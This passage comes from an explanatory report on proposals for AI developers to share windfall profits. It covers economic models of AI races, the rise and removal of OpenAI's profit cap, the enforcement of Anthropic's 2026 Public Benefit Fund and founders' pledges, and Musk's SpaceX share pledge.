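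Rivals could share the winnings by owning stock in one another. Alphabet, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it already gains when Anthropic does well. Rivals could also share knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, and finds that such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it.

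Competition law is a serious obstacle to payments between companies. Regulators object when rivals share profits because sharing weakens their reason to compete, which is what these payments are meant to do. Paying the public instead avoids most of this problem, but it also does less to slow developers down unless they care a good deal about where the money goes.

### Influence, doubt and disagreement

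A pledge could even speed up the race if the winner decides where the donations go. Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that control over a huge charitable budget would be a prize in itself for a chief executive with political interests. If a founder owns 10% of a company that has pledged half its profits, the founder's own share falls from 10% of the profits to 5%, but the founder also directs the half that goes to charity. Losing becomes worse too, because a rival with different politics would direct that money.

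A reader of the post pointed out that under the 2020 proposal the money would go to a separate distributor. Larks replied that no company was known to have set one up and that executives would have a lot of influence over its design. Larks suggests that all the companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, which should remove the extra incentive because the same causes would get the money whoever won. Larks also suggests paying investors in every company trying to build such AI, but thinks this would probably break antitrust law.

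Winning may also bring fame, military contracts or a say in how governments regulate AI, which a pledge of profits cannot share. If these make up half the value of winning, a firm that donates all its profit gives away only half of the prize, and safety in the worked example rises no higher than 72%.

Doubts about payment weaken the effect in a similar way. If both firms think the winner is only 50% likely to pay, a 65% pledge works like one half as large, and safety falls from 100% to 55%. A firm that expects its rival to escape the contract will race now, so the legal weaknesses of the Windfall Clause matter long before any money is due.

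For sharing to slow the race, the firms must generally also agree about the danger. A runner-up that believes its AI will be safe at any speed sees no added risk in speeding up to overtake the leader. Sharing deters such a firm only if it removes the whole difference between winning and losing. Much of the industry may hold this belief.

### Races without a single winner

Real developers earn money during the race, and a company that falls behind can stay in business. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which two players chose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, with a private risk of a setback. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. But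 unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the other player did, so players would still have had a reason to choose it if the prize had been split.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no final prize. Two firms earn profits continuously and can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, self-interest leads them to keep pace with safety research, without any transfer between them. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

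*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which stopping is permanent. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but if each learns of the other's decision only after a long delay, both may continue until a disaster occurs. Sharing profits would make each firm willing to stop sooner, because it would gain less by pulling ahead. The firms would still need some form of monitoring to find out whether the other had stopped. Information is therefore useful in this model, contrary to the 2013 finding that it is dangerous, because a firm can respond when it sees its rival slow down. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once.

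### How much of the prize would have to go

The model closest to current conditions supports sharing more strongly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs after AI can automate machine learning engineering but before it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Reaching the second milestone early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. Each lab also has an ordinary business that it keeps unless a catastrophe occurs.

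In the main scenario, the prize is half of the industry's total value. The labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize is only a quarter of the value, capability research falls to 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

Gan does not model a windfall pledge, but the equations imply how large one would have to be to have this effect. Either the labs would have to pool half of the prize and split it equally, or the winner would have to give two-thirds of it to the public. In this model, public payments would slow the race even if the labs placed no value on them, because each lab still has its ordinary business to protect. A flat levy on everything the labs own would not slow them, since it would shrink that business along with the prize. This supports the Windfall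 Clause's exemption for ordinary profits, although the clause's rates are again too low.

If the labs pooled the entire prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. A common rule on research spending would lower it to 6%, because each lab would then also account for the danger it creates for the others. In a version that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, pooling would lower it to about 10% and a common rule to about 4%. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same direction for states deciding whether to pause.

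Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that with enough competitors, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A firm with a claim on the winner's profits would have less reason to race, so sharing may matter more as the industry grows.

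The two 2026 models differ on what one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to a more cautious pace. In Gan's main scenario, rivals slow down only partly. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power, which achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. A windfall pledge by a single company would probably achieve less than that, because it would not reduce what its rivals stand to win.

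## OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025

In 2019, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and promised everything above the cap to a nonprofit. No other frontier developer has adopted a profit-sharing cap on this scale. OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it was still losing money and before the nonprofit had received any money from the cap.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019, its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. A nonprofit has no owners and cannot raise money by selling shares, so OpenAI (2019) announced a partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. The investors were limited partners, who would share in the profits but not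 run the business. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership.

OpenAI agreed a cap on returns with every investor in advance, and it also capped the returns of employees who held a stake. In the first round the cap was 100 times the sum invested. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress. All profit above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could earn $1 billion before the cap applied. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The nonprofit's rate was therefore 0% up to the cap and 100% above it, while the Windfall Clause's top rate is 50%. The cap also depended on each investor's return instead of world output, so the nonprofit could have started receiving money well before OpenAI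 earned a windfall.

OpenAI added some protection against self-dealing. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at once, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Investors and staff agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. But OpenAI warned that it might update the arrangement as the world changed.

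The cap might also have helped slow a race between developers. OpenAI even said that, to avoid a race, it was willing to merge with a developer that shared its values and pay its own investors little or nothing. But a cap of 100 times their investment was probably too high to change how early investors behaved. The nonprofit's board would also have controlled any profits above the cap, so OpenAI's leaders could still have gained influence over a vast charitable budget, the same incentive that Larks warned the Windfall Clause could create.

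### Lower caps that could rise again

Later investors had different caps, according to Fortune (2019), and Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor instead of deriving it from the company's valuation. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". With a cap of nine times the investment, an investor who put in $10 million could earn no more than $90 million.

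OpenAI also changed the rules in investors' favour. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. After ten increases, the first-round investor with $10 million in the company could have kept $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion, and after twenty, $38 billion. It is unclear whether the increase applied to every investor. If it did, the nonprofit's claim was shrinking before anyone proposed to remove it.

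### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. Two state attorneys general, the chief legal officers who supervise charities in their states, could object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had authority because OpenAI had incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California because the nonprofit did business and held assets there. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024.

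Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that if the nonprofit was going to give up control, it should at least be paid for it. Buyers usually pay a premium for shares that give them control of a company, and Weissman estimated that OpenAI's premium was worth at least $30 billion (The Markup, 2025). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans. Former employees helped organise open letters against the conversion, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, had already sued.

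In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, with the power to appoint the new company's directors, but it still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman explained that the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong developers. This is a weak argument for removing the caps, because if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, its investors will never reach them and keeping them costs investors nothing.

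*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, from the newsletter Obsolete, argues that the press and the public treated the concession on control as a great victory, although the final plan gave OpenAI most of what it had originally wanted. The nonprofit's claim on future profits attracted less attention. In September, OpenAI's chair announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would get an equity stake worth more than $100 billion in exchange.

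Investors had strong leverage in these talks. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to return $26.6 billion to them if it had kept the caps, and SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment only as the deal closed. Microsoft could have blocked the change but agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

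### What the attorneys general required

Bonta's office signed its terms with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that Delaware would not object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contain much the same conditions, and most of them concern control and safety:

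- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The head of that committee sits only on the nonprofit's board, and within a year a second director must do the same.
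- The company gives the nonprofit access to its models, research and staff, which under California's terms is free of charge.

OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its right to appoint directors. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which its board may give up.

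These conditions may restrain OpenAI more than the cap did. A committee that can halt a release affects how fast OpenAI moves now, whereas the cap would have mattered only after enormous profits. But the committee may not be independent, because when the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except the committee's head, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Todor Markov, a former employee quoted by Obsolete, was more hopeful because the nonprofit's directors owe a legal duty to the mission that an attorney general can enforce.

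Neither state's published terms mention the profit cap, fix the size of the nonprofit's stake, or require the nonprofit to spend any particular sum. California's memorandum says only that the state relied on OpenAI's information, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, but the state's announcement does not estimate what the capped profits might have been worth.

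### The new division of shares

The recapitalisation of 28 October 2025 turned OpenAI's for-profit business, by then a limited liability company, into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All these shareholders own ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

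The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later on agreed terms. It will get shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number will increase the further the price is above that level. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so it would have to be worth more than roughly $5 trillion, or more still if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were worth $5 trillion.

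The Foundation's 26% stake is not guaranteed. If OpenAI issues new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the stake falls to 23.4% unless the Foundation buys some of them. At OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, an undiluted 26% would be worth $325 billion, but the money OpenAI has raised since the stake was set has probably diluted it.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the cap, the nonprofit receives nothing until investors and employees have received their full entitlement, and everything after that. With a stake, it owns about a quarter of the company from the start, however well the company does.

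The table compares the two arrangements at three company values, treating each value as all the profit that OpenAI will ever pay its owners. It assumes that the nonprofit is paid last under the cap, that its stake stays at 26% and that the warrant pays nothing. OpenAI has not published the total that capped investors and employees could have earned, so the table uses two guesses, $500 billion and $2 trillion.

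| Company value | Nonprofit under the cap, if capped claims total $500 billion | Nonprofit under the cap, if capped claims total $2 trillion | Nonprofit with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | nothing | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.4 trillion | $28.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The first value is what OpenAI was worth at the recapitalisation, and the second is roughly the value at which the warrant begins to pay. The third comes from Obsolete, which applied the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's value to OpenAI.

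If capped claims total $500 billion, the nonprofit does better under the cap once the company is worth more than about $680 billion. That threshold rises to $2.7 trillion if the claims total $2 trillion. The warrant reduces the cap's advantage at high valuations, but even a warrant worth a few hundred billion dollars would not eliminate it if the company were worth $5 trillion.

Nobody knew in 2025 which of these values OpenAI would reach, so the fair price of the cap depended on the odds. Suppose OpenAI would end up worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion, and capped claims were $2 trillion. The cap was then worth more on average than the stake if the chance of reaching $5 trillion was above about 7%. With capped claims of $500 billion, a 4% chance would have been enough. Investors who valued the money-losing company at $500 billion presumably thought its chance of growing tenfold was at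 least that high.

If the reported 20% annual increase applied to every cap and OpenAI had paid nothing out in the meantime, claims of $500 billion would have grown to $7.7 trillion after 15 years. The nonprofit would have received nothing from a company worth $5 trillion. Claims of $2 trillion would have grown to almost $31 trillion, leaving the nonprofit almost nothing even in the largest case. The nonprofit therefore stood to gain a great deal from the cap if OpenAI succeeded quickly, but perhaps very little if success took until 2040.

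### The arguments for and against the exchange

Critics think the nonprofit sold its claim for far too little. Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history and argued that control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company, before counting any profits above the caps. On that view, the 26% stake barely covers the value of control. But the Foundation kept control, at least formally, so it is hard to count that full value as a loss. The stronger complaint is about the profits above the caps. Obsolete points out that the caps would matter only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, and concludes from how hard OpenAI fought to remove them that investors now saw a real chance of reaching them.

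OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. It told Bonta in its May letter that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times hardly limits fundraising. That is true of the first round, but later caps were much lower. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $300 billion with a cap of five times would reach the limit when the company was worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, is close to that. Such an investor takes the full risk of failure but gives up most of the chance of a very large gain, and could instead buy uncapped shares in a rival.

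OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would have money sooner. Announcing the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The timing matters if the money is meant to prepare society for AI, because a payment that arrives after the disruption cannot do that. The stake also has value if OpenAI becomes merely a successful company, in which case the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap.

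These are good reasons for a different arrangement, but they do not justify the nonprofit giving up its whole claim. The need for new capital explains why OpenAI would offer new investors uncapped shares, but not why it should lift the caps on existing investors, unless they could have blocked the deal, as Microsoft could. The nonprofit could have asked for a warrant that started paying at a much lower value, or for most of the profit above a very high threshold. Its directors had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but without a published valuation of the caps, outsiders cannot check whether the price was fair.

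### What the Foundation has paid out

On the day of the recapitalisation, Taylor announced that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning practical ways to limit the harm AI does. The announcement gave no deadline for spending the money.

The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, presumably the warrant, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, and IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred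 million dollars.

The approved grants equal 4% of the $25 billion commitment, but actual progress must be smaller because some of the money went to causes outside health and AI resilience. The grants are about 0.6% of the $167 billion in assets the Foundation held at the end of 2025. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) points out that American law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% a year. That would be over $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but the rule does not apply because it is not legally a private foundation. Nearly all of its wealth is also in a company whose shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange, which makes it harder to raise cash. After OpenAI lists, which it plans to do in 2027, the Foundation would have less excuse for paying out so little.

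Most of the OpenAI Foundation's grants whose location is known went to American organisations. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million for 208 community groups across the United States, followed by another $9.5 million. A second $50 million came in October 2026 for 163 nonprofits, all in the United States, according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The Foundation is also giving more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers in other countries should be able to use, according to Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026).

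The clearest transfer to people in poorer countries is $60 million for weather and crop-disease forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) says the forecasts should reach 100 million farmers in three years, which works out to 60 cents a farmer. Part of the money goes to American universities working on the forecasts, so less than $60 million is spent abroad. A separate $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation invites applications from cities around the world. Even if the whole $50 million came from OpenAI's side and went abroad, the two programmes would account for only about 11% of the $1 billion. Other grants may have crossed borders, but the announced sums are very small for an organisation whose mission is to benefit all of humanity.

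### Musk's lawsuit

The last serious threat to the restructuring was the case Musk brought in 2024. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, accused it, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a report that Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion.

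The trial in Oakland, California, lasted about three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Because of its finding on timing, the jury did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped in a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal.

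The ruling shows how hard it is for a private person to defend a charitable promise. A donor has to prove a right to sue, and must sue within a few years of learning about the breach, when its effects may still be unclear. The ruling does not establish that OpenAI was entitled to remove the cap, or that the nonprofit received a fair price.

### Who could have enforced the cap

The nonprofit had the best legal claim to the excess profits, and its board agreed to give them up. Because the parties to a contract can usually change it by consent, investors needed only to persuade the nonprofit to release them from their promise. Most of the nonprofit's directors were about to serve on the board of the company that wanted the change. The safeguards of 2019 kept directors with a financial stake from voting on decisions that involved a conflict of interest, but a director with no shares may still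 want the company to grow.

The attorneys general could have gone to court on the public's behalf. Under Delaware law, Jennings represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. But an attorney general is elected by the voters of one state, and what they want may differ from what the other eight billion beneficiaries need. The first term in the California memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the document also mentions the company's contribution to California's jobs and tax revenue. A farmer in Malawi, whose share of the excess might have exceeded a year's income, had no part in the negotiation and no right to challenge its result.

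The Windfall Clause has the same weakness. Its distributor can sue a company that refuses to pay, but could also agree to cancel the debt, especially if the company chose the distributor's directors. A stronger contract would forbid the distributor to release the company without the consent of an outside body that gains nothing from the company's growth. It would also let several independent organisations in different countries sue if the distributor tried. OpenAI's cap had neither protection, and removing it required only that OpenAI's boards and investors consent and that two state officials not object.

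## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and its founders' pledges

On 18 October 2026, a month before its stock began trading, Anthropic announced that it would place 5% of its shares in a new company, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and might add more as Anthropic's value rose. Anthropic owns the fund outright and decides what it pays out. No outside body has a claim under this scheme, whereas OpenAI's earlier one gave its nonprofit a contractual claim to profits above the cap, which the nonprofit agreed to give up.

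### The first 5%

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) set out the plan in a few paragraphs, and the company's Form S-1 added detail eight days later. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer built with Anthropic's model Claude, quotes the main passages of both. In the S-1, Anthropic reported contributing 846,840,960 shares to the fund, or 5% of its fully diluted shares on 30 June. A fully diluted count includes shares a company has promised but not yet issued, such as those staff can obtain through options.

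Anthropic listed at $83 a share, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). At that price, the fund's shares were worth $70.3 billion, or about 4.7% of the company. The fund's stake had fallen from 5% because Anthropic had issued more shares since June, including in the offering itself.

Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price, the fund's shares were worth about $94 billion. On the higher estimate of Anthropic's value in early December, nearly $2.2 trillion, they were worth a little over $100 billion.

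### How the stake could grow

Anthropic's board may issue the fund up to another 2% of the company's shares each time the share price reaches a new milestone. The first milestone is 50% above the $83 listing price, and each later one is 50% above the one before. The board can issue the shares only if the closing price was above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and the average price over the ten days before the issue was also above it. In early December, Anthropic's value was just short of the first milestone. Because the shares have traded only since November, the board could not add the first 2% before about April 2027.

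Token Runner adds up the steps to get 7%, 9% and 11%. The table below also shows the stake after dilution, assuming that the board adds the full 2% each time and that Anthropic issues no other shares.

| Share price | Company's value on reaching it | Stake by simple addition | Stake after dilution | Value of the fund's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (listing price) | $1.5 trillion | 5% | 4.7% | $70 billion |
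| $124.50 | $2.25 trillion | 7% | 6.6% | $150 billion |
| $186.75 | $3.4 trillion | 9% | 8.4% | $294 billion |
| $280.13 | $5.3 trillion | 11% | 10.2% | $547 billion |

The diluted figures are lower because the fund starts below 5% and each new batch of shares enlarges the total. Anthropic will also issue shares to staff and perhaps to new investors, so the stake would probably be smaller still. The rule has no stated final milestone. If the share price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones and the stake could reach 15% by simple addition, well below the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI.

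Anthropic compared the steps to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives, and said it was directing that equity to the public instead. The comparison is apt, except that an executive who meets the targets usually has a contract and can sue for the shares, while the fund's steps are at the board's discretion. Even if the share price passed every milestone, the board could decline to add equity without breaking a promise.

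The steps are also too small to slow a race much. If the share price reached the third milestone, the fund would receive about an eighth of the increase in Anthropic's value since the listing. In Gan's model of three AI labs, capability research fell sharply only when the winner gave the public two-thirds of the prize. The fund gives rival developers no claim on Anthropic's success either, and its budget grows fastest if Anthropic pulls ahead.

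### How Anthropic reaches "roughly 20%"

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will be dedicated to the public good. Only the fund's 5% is new. The rest comes from the seven co-founders, who pledged at the company's founding to give away 80% of their holdings, and from a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares that staff pledge.

Anthropic has not published a breakdown, but the listing price allows an estimate. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion, about 7.5% of $1.5 trillion. (The founders would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each.) Adding the fund's 5% gives about 12.5%, so staff pledges and the company's match should account for the remaining 7.5% or so.

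About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching programme. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that early hires could have each share they gave matched with three more, so a gift of 100 shares brought a charity 400. The programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses.

The 20% total combines gifts from individuals and from the company. Founders and staff give their own shares, while the fund and the match come at the expense of all shareholders, including outside investors. If the company itself has a duty to share its gains, only the fund and the match count towards it. Even if Anthropic had matched every staff gift at three to one, its own contribution would be about 11% of its shares.

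Few technology executives who promised to give away their fortunes have "actually managed to empty the safe", the historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard. Anthropic's founders made their promise early, when their shares were worth very little and they had little money to give up. Keeping it will cost them money but won't reduce their control of the company. The S-1 describes a special share, Class F, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A company that the founders organised together holds this share, and they could give away 80% of their ordinary shares without losing any of those votes.

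### Why the fund is not a charity

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners can largely write their own rules. The usual alternative is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, which must serve charitable purposes. Anthropic said it wanted to be able to switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example was workers who lose out as AI changes the labour market. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, but thought the pace of AI progress might call for something bolder.

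This is a reasonable argument for some kinds of payment. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can pay individuals in ways that a charity cannot. Charities can still pay some individuals, though. GiveDirectly, a nonprofit, sends cash straight to poor households. A charity would have more difficulty paying a laid-off programmer who still has savings, which an LLC could do freely.

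This flexibility weakens oversight. An LLC has to disclose less than a charity does, and no law requires it to pay out a minimum each year, so the board can withhold distributions for as long as it likes. If the 5% rule for private foundations applied to the fund, it would have to distribute about $3.5 billion a year at the listing price. Anthropic gives up a tax advantage by choosing this form, since it can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity.

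The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Anthropic does keep control. Until its board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides who gets what, and the fund may donate, transfer or sell its shares. The owner of an LLC can normally also close it and take back its assets, unless the LLC's rules prevent this.

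Anthropic's board has some independence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The people running Anthropic may therefore have considerable influence over a very large charitable budget, which is the extra prize that Larks feared would speed up a race.

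Anthropic promised in October to publish the fund's structure and governance "in the coming months". It is not known to have done so by early December 2026.

### Whether the gift has happened

Anthropic's announcement and its S-1 differ on whether the fund already has its shares. The announcement made the 5% "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, the S-1 described the shares as contributed and, according to Token Runner, did not mention a vote. On the day of the filing, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reported that shareholders still had to approve the fund after the listing. On 22 November, Pollard still described the 5% as a plan.

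Shareholders may have approved the gift between the two documents. Delaware law allows them to do this in writing, without a meeting, and a company that has not yet listed can often collect the signatures within days. The press reports could then have repeated the condition in the announcement. The S-1 is the better evidence, because investors can sue a company over false statements in it. If a vote was still to come after the listing, shareholders would almost certainly approve the gift, since the founders' special share gives them a majority of the votes on most matters.

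The transfer changes little in either case, because the shares have only moved from Anthropic to a company it owns. The S-1 lists them as legally outstanding but excludes them from the accounting total while the fund holds them. They are non-voting Class N shares, which generally become ordinary voting shares when an outsider receives them. Until then, no outsider owns more than before. Mittendorf said the announcement showed an intention to act in the future "rather than an act now", which is still a fair description of the fund after the S-1.

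### Who could enforce the promises

The public cannot make Anthropic pay, because only shareholders can sue over its public purpose. Brian Israel, a lawyer for the company, told TIME that its legal form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". The fund cannot realistically sue either, because it would be suing its own parent. State attorneys general had a say over OpenAI's nonprofit but probably have none over an LLC that belongs to a business.

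Shareholders have little reason to demand that the company give away more. They would also struggle to argue that it is giving away too much, since anyone who bought at the listing could have read about the 5% and the later steps first. The disclosure therefore protects a board that wants to be generous but puts no pressure on one that does not. Anthropic's promise that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving is even weaker, because it appears in the announcement but not in the S-1.

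The founders' pledges may also be hard to enforce. American courts sometimes hold donors to a written pledge, particularly when a named charity has relied on it, for instance by starting construction. A general promise to give to good causes gives no particular charity a legal claim. The founders have not announced a schedule or a list of recipients, and a founder who broke the pledge would mainly risk embarrassment in front of colleagues and staff who had joined partly because of it.

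The staff programme is the firmest part of the 20%, though it has attracted less attention than the fund. Many employees are likely to give through a donor-advised fund, a charity that holds donors' gifts in separate accounts and lets them recommend grants. Once shares are in the account, neither the employee nor Anthropic can take them back. The money may still stay there for years, because American law sets no deadline for each account to pay out. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), but many cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027.

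### Who might receive the money

Anthropic has not named any recipients or reserved any part of the fund for people outside the United States. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in May that she expected the company's success to help "everyone around the world" share in the prosperity AI creates. But if the fund focuses on helping workers, the announcement's main example, it could spend mostly in rich countries, where more people do office work that AI can take over.

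The choice of recipients will matter more than the exact size of the stake. At the listing price, the fund could give a million displaced workers $70,000 each, or give everyone alive less than $9, once. One advantage of paying workers is that a fund made up of AI shares will tend to be richest when AI is most profitable, which may also be when most workers need help. But if a rival's AI replaced the workers, Anthropic's shares might fall just as the need grew.

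Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment and advised the fund to support existing effective nonprofits. He warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that business success had made them wise about giving. He also wanted evidence before getting excited about a plan that was still "so abstract".

The personal gifts may do more for poor countries than the fund does. Several founders and employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good, which often means health programmes in poor countries. Pollard reports that charities are already preparing. GiveDirectly has found investors to help it supply many more mobile phones, which people need to receive its payments. Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, raised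 its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money for such work. These steps reflect what charities expect, but the founders and staff could still choose other causes. In the first report of a founder's gift after the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children.

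On 19 October, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk also made a pledge to American children. He promised to give one share of SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, "to every kid in America" in 2027 (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026). This would require more than 70 million shares and give nothing to children in other countries. The pledge is simpler than Anthropic's because the recipients are known, each would own a share outright, and no board would decide who deserved one. A child who received nothing would probably have no legal claim, since courts rarely enforce a bare promise of a gift, but every family could see whether Musk had kept his promise.

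## Dividends from AI paid to a nation or to everyone

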